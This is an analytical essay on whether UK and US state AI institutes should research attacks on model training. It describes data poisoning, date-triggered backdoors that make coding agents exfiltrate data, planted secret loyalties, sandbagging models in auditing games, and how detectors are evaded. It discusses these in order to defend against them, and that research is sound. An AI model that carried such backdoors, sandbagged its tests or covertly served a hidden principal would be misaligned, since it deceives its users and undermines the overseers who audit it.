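# Should State AI Safety Institutes Do Attack Research on Model Training?

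## What would it mean for a state AI institute to attack model training?

State AI institutes are government bodies that test and study advanced AI. Two prominent ones are the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Much of their work is testing models that companies have finished or nearly finished. Staff give a model questions and tasks, look at what it does, and sometimes examine its internal workings.

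But a model can go wrong before that point. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, acquire their behaviour by training on enormous amounts of text, and someone who tampers with the training can change how a model behaves long afterwards. Attack research means deliberately tampering with training under controlled conditions to find out which attacks work and how to defend against them. In ordinary computer security, organisations have for decades hired people to break into their systems before someone else does. Whether state AI institutes should do the same for model training is less settled, and the answer depends a good deal on which attacks and whose models are involved.

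### How developers make a model, and who could interfere

The training pipeline is everything that produces a model: the data, the training steps, and the code, machines and people involved. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) treats the stages as security boundaries as well as steps in time, which is useful because the access an attacker needs changes from one stage to the next.

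Developers start by collecting text from the web, code repositories and public datasets, as *Data Security in Large Language Models* (2025) describes. An attacker can interfere at this stage by publishing something the developer will later collect, without any access to the company. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) found that outsiders can plant text in web-scale training data at practical scale. Developers collecting text in a language with little of it online are probably more exposed, because an attacker needs less material to make up a noticeable share. Developers who publish their data sources and filtering tools, as the makers of the open model Olmo do, also give an attacker something to study, though nobody has yet measured how much that helps.

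The outsider lacks control over what happens to the planted text. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a policy report on tampering with AI systems, call this kind of attack "spray and pray" because the attacker cannot tell whether the text will survive filtering, whether the developer will select it for training, or whether it will have the intended effect.

Next, the developer filters the data by removing duplicates, discarding poor text and trying to catch anything malicious. An outsider mostly has to guess how the filters work, but an employee, or an intruder with an employee's password, can read them and write text that passes, or quietly weaken them. Even a very good filter can still let through enough poison to corrupt a model. Banerjee and Aarne give an example in which this takes 287,000 tokens (word fragments), a figure from an experiment with 250 documents. If the filter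 catches 99.9% of the poison, the attacker has to plant 287 million tokens, or about 0.00029% of a training set of 100 trillion. The example assumes that 287,000 tokens would also corrupt a model hundreds of times larger than any in the experiment, so it is only an illustration.

In pre-training, the longest stage, the model learns to predict the next token across the whole dataset. Someone would need access to the machines, the code or the stored data to interfere at this stage. Banerjee and Aarne think that crude changes to the weights (the numbers that make up the model, which training adjusts) would be easy to spot, since developers save copies at intervals and could see a sudden drop in performance by comparing them. Subtler changes are harder to detect. Anyone can check a finished file against its fixed digital fingerprint, but this doesn't work during training, because the weights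 change at every step and there is no stable version to compare them with.

Post-training turns this raw predictor into an assistant. Developers show the model examples of good answers and reward it for responses that people rate highly. Most of the data is private, so an attacker generally has to be inside the company. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that companies vet this data less closely than web data because they worry more about the internet than about their own staff. Outsiders can also attack a company that trains on its users' feedback, because a group of users could keep giving bad answers high ratings. Potential inside attackers range from junior engineers who handle the data to executives who can override security controls. They may also include AI systems, since companies already use models to write code and want them to help build later models.

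An attacker can also target the weights in storage or after release. Someone with access to the store could swap the real weights for a poisoned set, so Banerjee and Aarne want developers to sign each saved version and check the signature at every later stage. If the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download (an "open-weight" release), strangers can alter a copy and publish it again. *SilentCall* (2026) studies this case. The attacker is whoever trains and uploads the model, and the victim is a user who picks it for its benchmark scores and never inspects it.

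Banerjee and Aarne rate states as the most likely attackers, followed by insiders and terrorist groups, and see misaligned AI agents as a danger for the near future. They think ordinary criminals are less likely to attack training because they can earn more from ransomware or from stealing the weights. This ranking is their judgement, and there are few known incidents to check it against.

### Poisoning, backdoors, secret loyalties and sabotage

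Data poisoning means putting material into training data so that the model learns something its developer did not intend. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, working alone, placed malicious text in public code repositories. The developers of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 included that text in its training data, and according to Banerjee and Aarne, users could then get past the model's safety guardrails. The term "poisoning" describes the method of attack, and what the attacker gains from it can vary a great deal.

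A backdoor is planted behaviour that a model shows only when a particular trigger is present. In *SilentCall* the trigger is the date. The training data come from about 9,000 generated conversations in which an assistant does programming work, each in two versions. In one, the system clock shows a year before 2026 and the assistant only does the work. In the other, the clock shows 2026 and the assistant also uploads data to storage the attacker controls. Someone who tested a model trained on these data with the clock set to 2025 would see nothing odd.

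A secret loyalty is a disposition, planted in a model, to covertly serve someone's interests. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* calls the beneficiary the principal, and suggests that it might be a state, a company or an executive of the firm that built the model. A standard backdoor ties a fixed trigger to a fixed action. A loyal model can be more flexible, and in the most flexible case it identifies opportunities to help its principal and chooses the most helpful action. The definition also requires intent. In July 2025, the model Grok 4 turned out to be consulting Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. Its maker, Musk's company xAI, acknowledged the behaviour and said it was unintended. If that is right, it was not a secret loyalty, though it might have looked like one from the outside.

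In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained Qwen models of three sizes to be loyal to a particular politician. When a user voiced extreme views that would help that politician if acted on, the models encouraged the user to act, and otherwise they behaved like ordinary assistants. The behaviour appeared in about 70% of the conversations designed to bring it out, and in at most 1% of those about a different politician. For comparison, Lamerton and Roger also trained a fixed-trigger backdoor, which worked nearly every time after fewer than 1,000 examples, whereas the loyalty training used about 60,000 conversations. Loyalties therefore seem harder to plant than backdoors, at least with this method.

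Lamerton and Roger call the loyalty in their paper "narrow" because it still depends on a specific situation, and they place backdoors and loyalties on one spectrum. Banerjee and Aarne's worst category is models that scheme on a principal's behalf without a trigger. They judged that existing models lacked the awareness and agency to do this, but thought that might change soon.

Model sabotage makes a model worse at its job. For example, a rival state might slip material into a coding model's training data so that it writes worse programs, and the company loses months finding out why. Banerjee and Aarne consider sabotage fairly easy to notice, because developers measure performance all the time.

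### The two institutes

AISI is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The government set it up in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in 2025. Its stated mission is to "equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks posed by ...", and it has over 100 technical staff. *Our Research Agenda* lists "independent technical partner to labs" among AISI's roles, which means testing companies' models and helping them fix the problems it finds. The agenda also covers attackers who control a model's training data or alter its weights, and in it AISI promises "stronger attacks to stress-test defences". Attack research therefore fits AISI's remit, but outsiders cannot easily tell how much AISI already does, because it does not publish all of its methods and objectives.

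The American institute has changed its name twice. The Biden administration founded it as the AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and CAISSI by October 2026. The last change follows the Trump administration's vocabulary. *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* (Dinner, 2026) reports on an executive order that renames AI "super intelligence", or SI.

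The mandate in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* directs CAISSI to lead "unclassified evaluations of SI capabilities that may pose risks to national security". The word "unclassified" suggests that secret work happens elsewhere, presumably among the defence and intelligence agencies with which CAISSI has to coordinate. The mandate also directs CAISSI to assess adversaries' systems for security vulnerabilities, including "the possibility of backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior". It does not mention attacks on the training of American models, although NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* lists data poisoning among the risks that one of the centre's teams assesses.

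CAISSI formally reports to the director of NIST, but its position is unsettled. In October 2026, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. A month later, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the centre had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research, and had been told to report informally to a White House office. CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

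Neither institute can compel a company to do anything. Leading American developers submit models to CAISSI voluntarily. AISI has no legal power to demand access either (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026), and changing that would take legislation. This mattered in autumn 2026, when the White House asked the leading companies to hold new models back from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them, and access took 17 days to return. AISI does not seem to want stronger powers, since its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) disclaims any wish to mandate requirements.

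The American position may be shifting. A House committee advanced a bill in June 2026 to put the centre into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three later, more ambitious proposals that would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. One would require approval before release, which the article says in effect formalises what the Trump administration already does. If so, companies have less freedom than the word "voluntary" implies, but the White House has the leverage over them, not CAISSI.

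### Six activities, from least to most intrusive

"Attacking model training" could mean anything from a small experiment on an institute's own computers to an intrusion into a company's flagship project. The examples below cover this range, starting with ordinary testing for comparison.

1. Testing released models. CAISI assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. Anyone can download such a model, so an institute needs nobody's permission.
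2. Testing models before release. Companies give AISI and CAISSI early access by agreement, and the institutes look for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards.
3. Training small models with planted flaws to try out detectors. Lamerton and Roger's experiment is of this kind: having planted the loyalty, they ran five standard auditing techniques and an automated auditor against it, and varied how much the auditor knew.
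4. Devising new attacks on models that the institute trains itself. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* describes contests in which a red team poisons a model and a blue team tries to detect the attack. The red team wins if its model escapes detection and then misbehaves in use, so it has every reason to invent something new.
5. Attacking a company's replica pipeline by consent. A replica pipeline is a separate copy of a training set-up, on which attackers can try things without touching a real product. Banerjee and Aarne propose something close to this: exercises led by the US government in which intelligence teams probe the security of AI infrastructure and private firms try to poison frontier models.
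6. Attacking a live training run, whose product the company means to release.

The dispute is mainly about activities 3 to 5. The institutes already test models before and after release. Attacking a live training run is hard to defend even if the company agrees, because a successful attack would damage the company's model, and developers still struggle to trace a behaviour to the training examples that caused it or to remove it cleanly.

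The list is not ordered by difficulty. An institute can plant flaws in small models (3) or devise new attacks (4) with its own computers and freely available models, so AISI could have continued both during the 17 days when companies withheld their new models. Attacking a replica (5) depends on a company's goodwill even more than pre-release testing does, because the company has to reveal how it trains its models as well as the models themselves.

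Trying out detectors is also harder to separate from devising new attacks than the numbering makes it look. Lamerton and Roger wanted to test auditing methods on a model with a narrow secret loyalty, but nobody had built one before, so they had to work out how. An institute that wants only to try out detectors will eventually need a flaw they haven't been tested on, and creating it will mean devising a new attack.

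## What can attacks on training do that tests of finished models miss?

The main technical argument for attack research is that some flaws planted in training rarely show up in tests. If a tester finds nothing wrong with a finished model, they can't tell whether the model is sound or the tests missed something. Researchers who plant a flaw themselves can count how often a test finds it. They also know how much tampering the flaw required, which they couldn't learn by testing a finished model. There is now a fair amount of evidence on both points, and not all of it favours attack research.

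### Why random prompts rarely find a backdoor

Suppose a backdoor responds to a share *p* of the prompts a tester might draw. The chance of triggering it at least once in *n* prompts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is one in a million, 10,000 prompts give the tester about a 1% chance, and reaching a 95% chance takes about three million. The attacker chooses *p* and can make it far smaller. Models commonly have vocabularies of 100,000 tokens or more, which allows at least 10¹⁵ three-token phrases. Trying each once, at a million prompts a second, would take about 32 years.

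Even if a test triggers a hidden behavior, testers may not notice it. A switch to gibberish would be obvious, but slightly less secure code could pass for an ordinary mistake.

Finding a trigger is sometimes easier than these sums suggest. Many triggers are not arbitrary phrases. The backdoor in *SilentCall* depends on the date, and a tester who thought of changing the clock would find it in a couple of tries. Backdoors also tend to respond to more inputs than the attacker intended. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) found that incomplete or corrupted versions of a trigger often worked, and that in some models a single token from it was enough. For those models, a tester has to search roughly 100,000 tokens rather than 10¹⁵ phrases.

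Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, tried this kind of search on a large scale. They built about 800 backdoored models with between 1 billion and 70 billion weights. They assumed a defender who has the weights and knows which bad behaviour to look for, but doesn't know the trigger or whether there is one. The simplest method they tested added each of about 24,000 tokens to some 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the bad behaviour followed. The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. Three more sophisticated methods, which use the model's gradients to guide the search, never found it. They kept finding generic jailbreaks, which are strings that break a model's safety training whether or not it has a backdoor.

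Hughes and colleagues put the real trigger among the 24,000 candidates, so the experiment shows that testers can often recognise a one-token trigger once they try it. Testing pairs of tokens from the same pool would require about 86 billion prompts for 576 million candidates. Testers also failed to recognise the trigger in some models. In one, it ranked only 345th, because hundreds of other strings broke the safety training just as well. Hughes and colleagues point out that this result is still useful to a defender, because a model that almost anything can jailbreak is suspicious in itself.

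One of their attacks had no trigger phrase. The model spoke badly of a particular famous person whenever that person came up, and searching token by token won't help a defender who doesn't already suspect the target. The secret loyalty that Lamerton and Roger planted poses the same problem, since it was also tied to one person, a politician.

### The 250-document study

The best evidence on how much tampering an attack takes comes from AISI, the AI company Anthropic, and the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an attacker needs only a fixed number of documents or, as earlier researchers had assumed, a percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. If attackers needed a percentage, attacks should become less practical as models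 grow, because 0.1% of a large model's training data is an enormous amount of text.

They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for getting the most out of a given amount of computing, so the largest models were trained on 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the text at random. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text, to separate the effect of more data from that of a bigger model. They ran each of the 24 combinations three times with different random seeds, for 72 models in all.

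The researchers chose a backdoor meant to make the model produce gibberish when the trigger phrase appeared, because they could measure this during pre-training. A backdoor that makes a model obey harmful requests shows only after the model has learned to refuse them. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens.

To measure success, Souly and colleagues gave each model 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of what it wrote. Perplexity measures how improbable each token is given the text before it, so gibberish scores high. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 in models of all four sizes by the end of training, and the models wrote normally without the trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents.

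The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text made no clear difference. The backdoor also appeared after a similar number of poisoned documents in models of each size, particularly in the runs with 500.

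Training from scratch is expensive, so the team used existing models for a second set of experiments. They took a half-trained version of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on a smaller dataset, gave much the same result. In OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, the language-switching backdoor needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to pass 80% success, whether the dataset held 1,000 or 100,000 examples.

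The results are much less alarming on whether the backdoor would survive the rest of a model's training. In Pythia, at least 1,700 further steps on clean text slowly weakened it, at a speed that depended on how the team had spread the poison. Near-misses of the trigger also quickly stopped working, which would make the backdoor harder to find by accident. In a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama model, the success rate fell close to zero after 100,000 examples of clean training.

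The team also imitated post-training by teaching poisoned models to answer German questions in English. About 100 examples cut the attack's success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and the same kind of training cut it almost to zero in Pythia. The test somewhat favoured the defender, because the training targeted the behaviour that the backdoor produced. Still, Souly and colleagues say they did not demonstrate an attack that survives realistic post-training, so their study doesn't establish that 250 documents could corrupt a product that a company releases.

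The study is also limited because it tested no model above 13 billion parameters and planted only simple, fairly harmless behaviours in pre-training. Anthropic, in its own account of the work, leaves open whether the pattern holds for larger models, or for backdoors that sabotage code or bypass safety guardrails, which earlier researchers had found harder to plant. It also doubts that the number of documents is an attacker's main problem, because getting any particular text into the training data is harder, and someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could simply make the page longer.

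I would not want to lean on the figure of 250 itself for these reasons.

The better-supported finding is that extra clean text did not dilute the attack, which nobody could have learned by testing finished models. The AI Security Institute's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* concludes, with similar caution, that such attacks could be more feasible than people had believed.

### What the number means for data filters

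If 250 poisoned documents must survive filtering and the filter catches a share *c* of poisoned documents, the attacker has to plant 250 ÷ (1 − *c*) on average. If the filter catches 99.9%, the attacker has to plant 250,000.

Banerjee and Aarne's figure of 287 million tokens is based on 1,150 tokens per document, but the study itself gives an average of 1,680. That average is consistent with the study's published share of the data, since 250 documents of that length contain 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of 260 billion. At 1,680 tokens each, 250,000 documents contain 420 million tokens.

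| Share of poison the filter catches | Documents to plant | Tokens | Share of a 100-trillion-token corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 25,000 | 42 million | 0.000042% |
| 99.9% | 250,000 | 420 million | 0.00042% |
| 99.99% | 2.5 million | 4.2 billion | 0.0042% |

Like Banerjee and Aarne's figure, these are extrapolations, because 100 trillion tokens is about 385 times as much text as any model in the study was trained on.

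The shares are tiny, but planting 250,000 documents takes far more work than planting 250. A good filter might well defeat a lone prankster, but probably not a state. The calculation also assumes that a filter catches or misses each document independently, and real filters don't work that way. A filter that recognises one poisoned document may recognise all the others written in the same way. But an attacker who has seen the filter may need to plant only slightly more than 250.

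Stricter filters also discard more useful text. A filter that wrongly removed 1% of a 100-trillion-token corpus would throw away a trillion tokens of good text, and Banerjee and Aarne expect even fairly good filters to make models less capable.

The 99.9% catch rate is an assumption, and the only way to learn a filter's real rate is to run poisoned data through it. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that developers do this routinely, by planting known malicious samples and checking that the filter removes them. This mild form of attack research measures how well a filter catches the kinds of poison that somebody has already thought of.

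### Poison that does nothing on its own

A developer might vet a new dataset by training a small model on it and looking for changes. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that a dataset can look harmless in this kind of test and still plant a backdoor once the developer mixes it with clean data.

In the main experiment, researchers told a model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A model can sometimes pick up a trait from another copy's output even when the output has no visible connection to the trait, but a fresh copy trained on these lists never answered in German. When the researchers added to the training data 100,000 number lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction, the new copy answered in German to 72% of prompts that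 mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

Longer training does not explain this. Training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps produced no German, and using 20 times as many poisoned lists produced German in at most 4% of answers. With the dataset fixed at 30,000 lists, the effect was strongest when 30% were poisoned and vanished when all were.

Clarke and colleagues explain the result with a simple regression model. In the poisoned lists, the name Michael and the task of writing numbers always occur together, so nothing in the data shows which of them goes with German. Training tends to attach the trait to the task, which is the more prominent of the two. Clean lists show the same task without the trait, which leaves the name. The share of the trait that the new model picks up is

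*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q* *n*_c))

where *n*ₚ and *n*_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *q* runs from 0 to 1 according to how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants *a* and *c* represent how strongly training resists attaching the trait to the task and to the trigger. With the values that Clarke and colleagues use for illustration (*a* = 50, *c* = 1,500), 5,000 poisoned examples alone give about 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean ones gives 76%, and adding unrelated ones changes nothing. This is close to what they measured, though they chose the constants themselves, so the match is weaker evidence than it looks.

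The effect was smaller for a more worrying behaviour. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned the model on examples of an assistant gaming its grading under an instruction to do so. The model trained on these examples alone gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of questions under that instruction, against 4.3% before training. When the examples made up only 20% of the data and the rest was clean, the figure rose to 15.7%, measured at each run's highest point. Under an ordinary instruction it stayed at 4.5%.

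These experiments used a small image classifier and two small language models fine-tuned on data the researchers constructed. Nobody has tested the effect in pre-training. In the 250-document study, extra clean data made little difference, so the effect evidently depends on the setting. But Clarke and colleagues give a reason to doubt any audit that clears one part of a dataset without considering the rest. Other researchers have produced poisoned data that passes screening even when the screener knows what to look for.

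Developers also build on datasets and partly trained models from elsewhere, which attackers can tamper with. In *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) describe how poisoned datasets and saved models can hijack coding agents and let an attacker run code on someone else's machine.

### How well can testers find a planted flaw?

In 2024 researchers at Anthropic planted backdoors in models that became known as sleeper agents, and several standard safety training methods failed to remove them. The backdoors lasted longer in larger models. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, note that one of these methods, in which the trainer provokes bad behaviour and then trains against it, can teach a model to hide its trigger better. However, the Anthropic researchers planted the backdoors during fine-tuning, so the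 experiment is weak evidence about poisoned web data.

Detection soon looked more promising than removal. Researchers built probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to predict when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the probes scored above 99% on AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a random bad case as more suspicious than a random normal one. They did so even when researchers built them using only generic examples that did not contain the trigger. But such a probe gives a warning only when the trigger is already in the prompt. It could be very useful for monitoring a deployed model, but a tester would still have to find the trigger first.

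In 2025 Marks and colleagues held an exercise in which four teams with different levels of access to a model looked for an objective that researchers had planted in it. Three teams found it, but the fourth, which could only prompt the model and had neither its weights nor its training data, did not. The result is suggestive at most, because the exercise involved only four teams and one model.

*AuditBench* (2026) found contrary evidence when it gave AI auditing agents various tools and measured how often they identified a model's hidden behaviour. The best black-box tools, which use only the model's answers, worked better than all the white-box tools, which look inside it. White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one group of models and made almost no difference on another. But some of the hidden behaviours, such as flattery and self-promotion, showed up in ordinary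 conversation, so an agent could find evidence of them just by talking to the model. An agent would find much less evidence of a backdoor with a narrow trigger this way.

White-box methods have done better on backdoors specifically. The scanner in Microsoft's February 2026 research relies on three signs:

- A trigger draws the model's attention almost regardless of the rest of the prompt.
- Backdoored models tend to repeat fragments of the data that poisoned them, sometimes including the trigger.
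- Approximate triggers often work.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The models had at most 14 billion parameters, and the backdoors produced a fixed output. Six other models had a backdoor that made them write insecure code, which varies from one answer to the next. The scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most of these six. Microsoft recommends the scanner as one of several layers of defence.

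Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak signs of leaked training data in a backdoored model of their own, so their method doesn't rely on it. They take a public model that they assume is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect model's internal activity on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts don't set off the backdoor, so the copy never learns it. They then run both models on a wide range of other prompts and look where they differ most.

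This method worked very well on a backdoor triggered by obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. It scored 0.78, where 1 is a perfect ranking of the suspicious prompts and a random order scores 0.18. On a rebuilt sleeper agent with an arbitrary marker as its trigger, it scored only 0.40, against 0.17 for a random order. It probably did worse there because hardly any natural prompt resembles the marker, whereas prompts about wizards resemble the Harry Potter trigger.

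Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looked for backdoor triggers by a calculation on a model's weights, without running the model. In two models that are tiny by current standards, the calculation identified a token of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors. Khilar then trained models to evade the calculation, and it failed on them, a weakness that tests on ordinary backdoors alone would have missed. Traces of the trigger remained in the weights, but the rule for choosing among candidates no longer ranked the trigger first.

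### Could better tests and records do the job instead?

A sceptic could accept all of this and still doubt that a state institute needs to invent attacks. Detection improved a good deal between 2024 and 2026, and researchers can test many detectors on existing flawed models. Hughes and colleagues released all of theirs, and an institute could use such models to compare detectors without poisoning any itself. Governments have also paid for detection research before, as the United States did through its TrojAI programme.

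Detectors may also improve because AI does. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that someone could turn a capable agent into a sleeper agent by editing fewer than ten neurons, and that frontier AI agents can spot the edits. But the researchers had to devise the attack to find this out.

Better records of where data came from would help developers trace and remove poisoned data if someone later found a backdoor, and would make it harder for an insider to tamper with the data unnoticed. Banerjee and Aarne want developers to keep the source and date of each web document, log every change to the data, and note which model wrote any synthetic text. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing features that reveal an example's source, so that those features can't serve as triggers, but they have not tested this.

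But a record of where a text came from doesn't show whether it is malicious. Pliny the Liberator planted text in public code repositories, and an accurate log would have correctly listed those repositories as the source. Complete records are also hard to keep. Banerjee and Aarne expect that storing the full state of a model at every training step would create major bottlenecks.

The sceptic's case is strongest for backdoors with a fixed trigger and a fixed output. An institute that has the weights can already find many of these with existing scanners, and would probably learn little from new attacks of the same kind. The case is weaker for triggers that depend on the situation, for secret loyalties, and for attackers who know which detector they must evade. Hughes and colleagues say their own attacks are not the most concerning, and that they would like to see trigger recovery tested on triggers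 that a few tokens can't describe.

The scanners need a model's weights and provenance checks need its training records, both of which companies guard closely. An institute that can only send prompts to a company's model can't use either method, however good the methods become. But it can download an open model, plant a flaw in it, and measure how often prompting alone finds the flaw.

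## What attack research on training have governments already done?

Governments already pay people to plant flaws in models and see whether anyone can find them, and AISI does some of this work itself. In the United States, an intelligence research agency began such a programme in 2020, and staff at NIST, the parent body of CAISI, helped to run it. Planting flaws to test detectors (activity 3 in the list above) is therefore established practice in at least two countries. AISI has also devised new attacks (activity 4). The published accounts of these programmes describe no attacks on a company's replica pipeline (activity 5) or on a live training run (activity 6).

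### AISI's red team

The AI Security Institute's Red Team includes a group that specialises in misuse. According to the institute's recruitment notice *Misuse Red Team*, which has a closing date of 30 September 2026, the group tests the safeguards of leading models, looks for new kinds of attack and builds tools that automate attacks. It shares its findings with companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and with British officials and other governments. One project offered to recruits is "investigating novel attacks and defences for data poisoning LLMs", which is almost the same wording as activity 4.

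AISI's best-known work on poisoning is its share of the 250-document study. Earlier researchers had already used poisoned text to make a model break down when it sees a trigger. The study added a measurement of how much poisoned text the attack needs as models and datasets grow. The study falls somewhere between activities 3 and 4. The team used only backdoors that trigger what Anthropic calls "low-stakes behaviors", so that a reader who copied the experiment would gain little.

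AISI has also studied attacks through the online interfaces that some companies offer so customers can fine-tune a model without receiving its weights. A malicious customer can use this access to get round the model's safeguards. In *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs*, Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025) found that a company cannot reliably prevent this by checking training examples and prompts one at a time. Clarke and colleagues' later experiments with mixed datasets gave a similar reason to distrust piecemeal checks.

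AISI and the research group EleutherAI have also tested a defence that developers build into training. In theory, a model that has never read about a dangerous subject should be harder to turn to harmful use later. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. For some models, they first removed text related to biological threats. A keyword search flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the main dataset. The stronger filter removed every flagged document. The weaker one did the same for most of the training, but for the last 50 billion tokens it passed flagged documents to a small classifier, which restored nearly half of them.

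The researchers then attacked the finished models by retraining them on text about biological threats, as anyone can do with a model whose weights are public. Existing safeguards that developers add in post-training usually fail within a few hundred steps of such retraining. The filtered models resisted it for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as the post-training safeguards in the comparison. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information that someone put in the prompt, and none of the defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied such information.

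*Deep Ignorance* is only indirect evidence about poisoning, because a keyword search works on a subject with its own vocabulary, but a poisoned document may contain no telltale words. It does bear on how strict filtering affects a model's abilities. Banerjee and Aarne expect even fairly good filters to make models less capable, but O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of unrelated abilities after removing 8% of the documents. They replaced the missing text by repeating some of what was left, and their models were not meant to compete with the best of their size, so a company might still see some loss.

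These two studies also show roughly the scale at which a state institute can work if it has partners. Training each *Deep Ignorance* model took about 2.3 × 10²² operations, and training the largest model in the 250-document study took about 2.0 × 10²², based on a common estimate of six operations per parameter per token. Leading companies use far more to train a commercial model.

AISI's clearest case of training flawed models to test detectors is an exercise on sandbagging, which means doing worse on a test than one could. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a red team trained some models to sandbag and a blue team tried to identify them. In a first trial round, the blue team had 40 person-hours to examine five models on eight tasks. Two of the five were sandbagging, one on a coding test and the other on tests of many kinds. The red team could restore their hidden ability with a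 password.

In the trial, the red team made only a token effort to hide anything. In the main game it tried harder, and it also gave the models that weren't sandbagging odd habits to make false alarms more likely. The blue team could not reliably tell the sandbagging models from the others. Nobody would have known this if AISI had tested only companies' models, because there would have been no record of which ones were sandbagging.

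The AI Security Institute (AISI) lists 13 Red Team posts from February 2025 to September 2026, and only one is about data poisoning. Most of the others concern the safeguards or behaviour of trained models. The post closest to activity 5, from July 2026, describes how AISI staff attacked the internal monitors of leading AI companies, presumably with the companies' consent. This suggests that companies will let a state institute attack something they run in-house, although it was not an attack on training.

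### TrojAI

The American work began earlier. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, announced a programme called TrojAI in February 2019 and began it the next year. "Trojan" is IARPA's word for a backdoor. There was little published research on backdoors at the time, and IARPA worried that government agencies would acquire models from outside suppliers without being able to see how they were trained.

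*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report, describes how the programme worked. In each round, a test team that included NIST staff prepared a batch of models, some clean and some with a planted backdoor. Research teams from universities and companies wrote detectors, programs that estimated whether a model contained a backdoor. The test team ran the detectors on models it had withheld from the research teams and posted the scores on a public leaderboard, which outsiders could also enter. After the round closed, the test team analysed where each detector had worked and where it had failed.

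There were more than 20 rounds between June 2020 and December 2024, judging by their names in NIST's *TrojAI Test and Evaluation Documentation* and in the final report. The first used image classifiers. Later rounds covered text, agents that learn by trial and error, and systems that detect malicious software. Modern language models were added only in April 2024, because researchers had few open-weight models to work on until Meta released LLaMA in 2023. In two late rounds, the teams had to remove a backdoor instead of finding one.

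Two families of detector emerged. Weight analysis, which includes Khilar's calculation, looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running it. It is quick, and it did best on small models when the tester had other models to compare them with, but in large models the traces were too faint. Trigger inversion works backwards from bad behaviour to the input that causes it. It takes much more computing, but Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially as the models got bigger.

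They are much more pessimistic about large language models. There are too many possible inputs, and a trigger can be as loose as an abstract concept or the context of a conversation. In their view, this makes traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible". They wrote this in January 2026, a month before Microsoft published its scanner. The scanner's results make the claim seem too broad for simple triggers. It may be about right for inversion, since the gradient-based searches in *ToxScreen* kept finding generic jailbreaks instead of the planted trigger.

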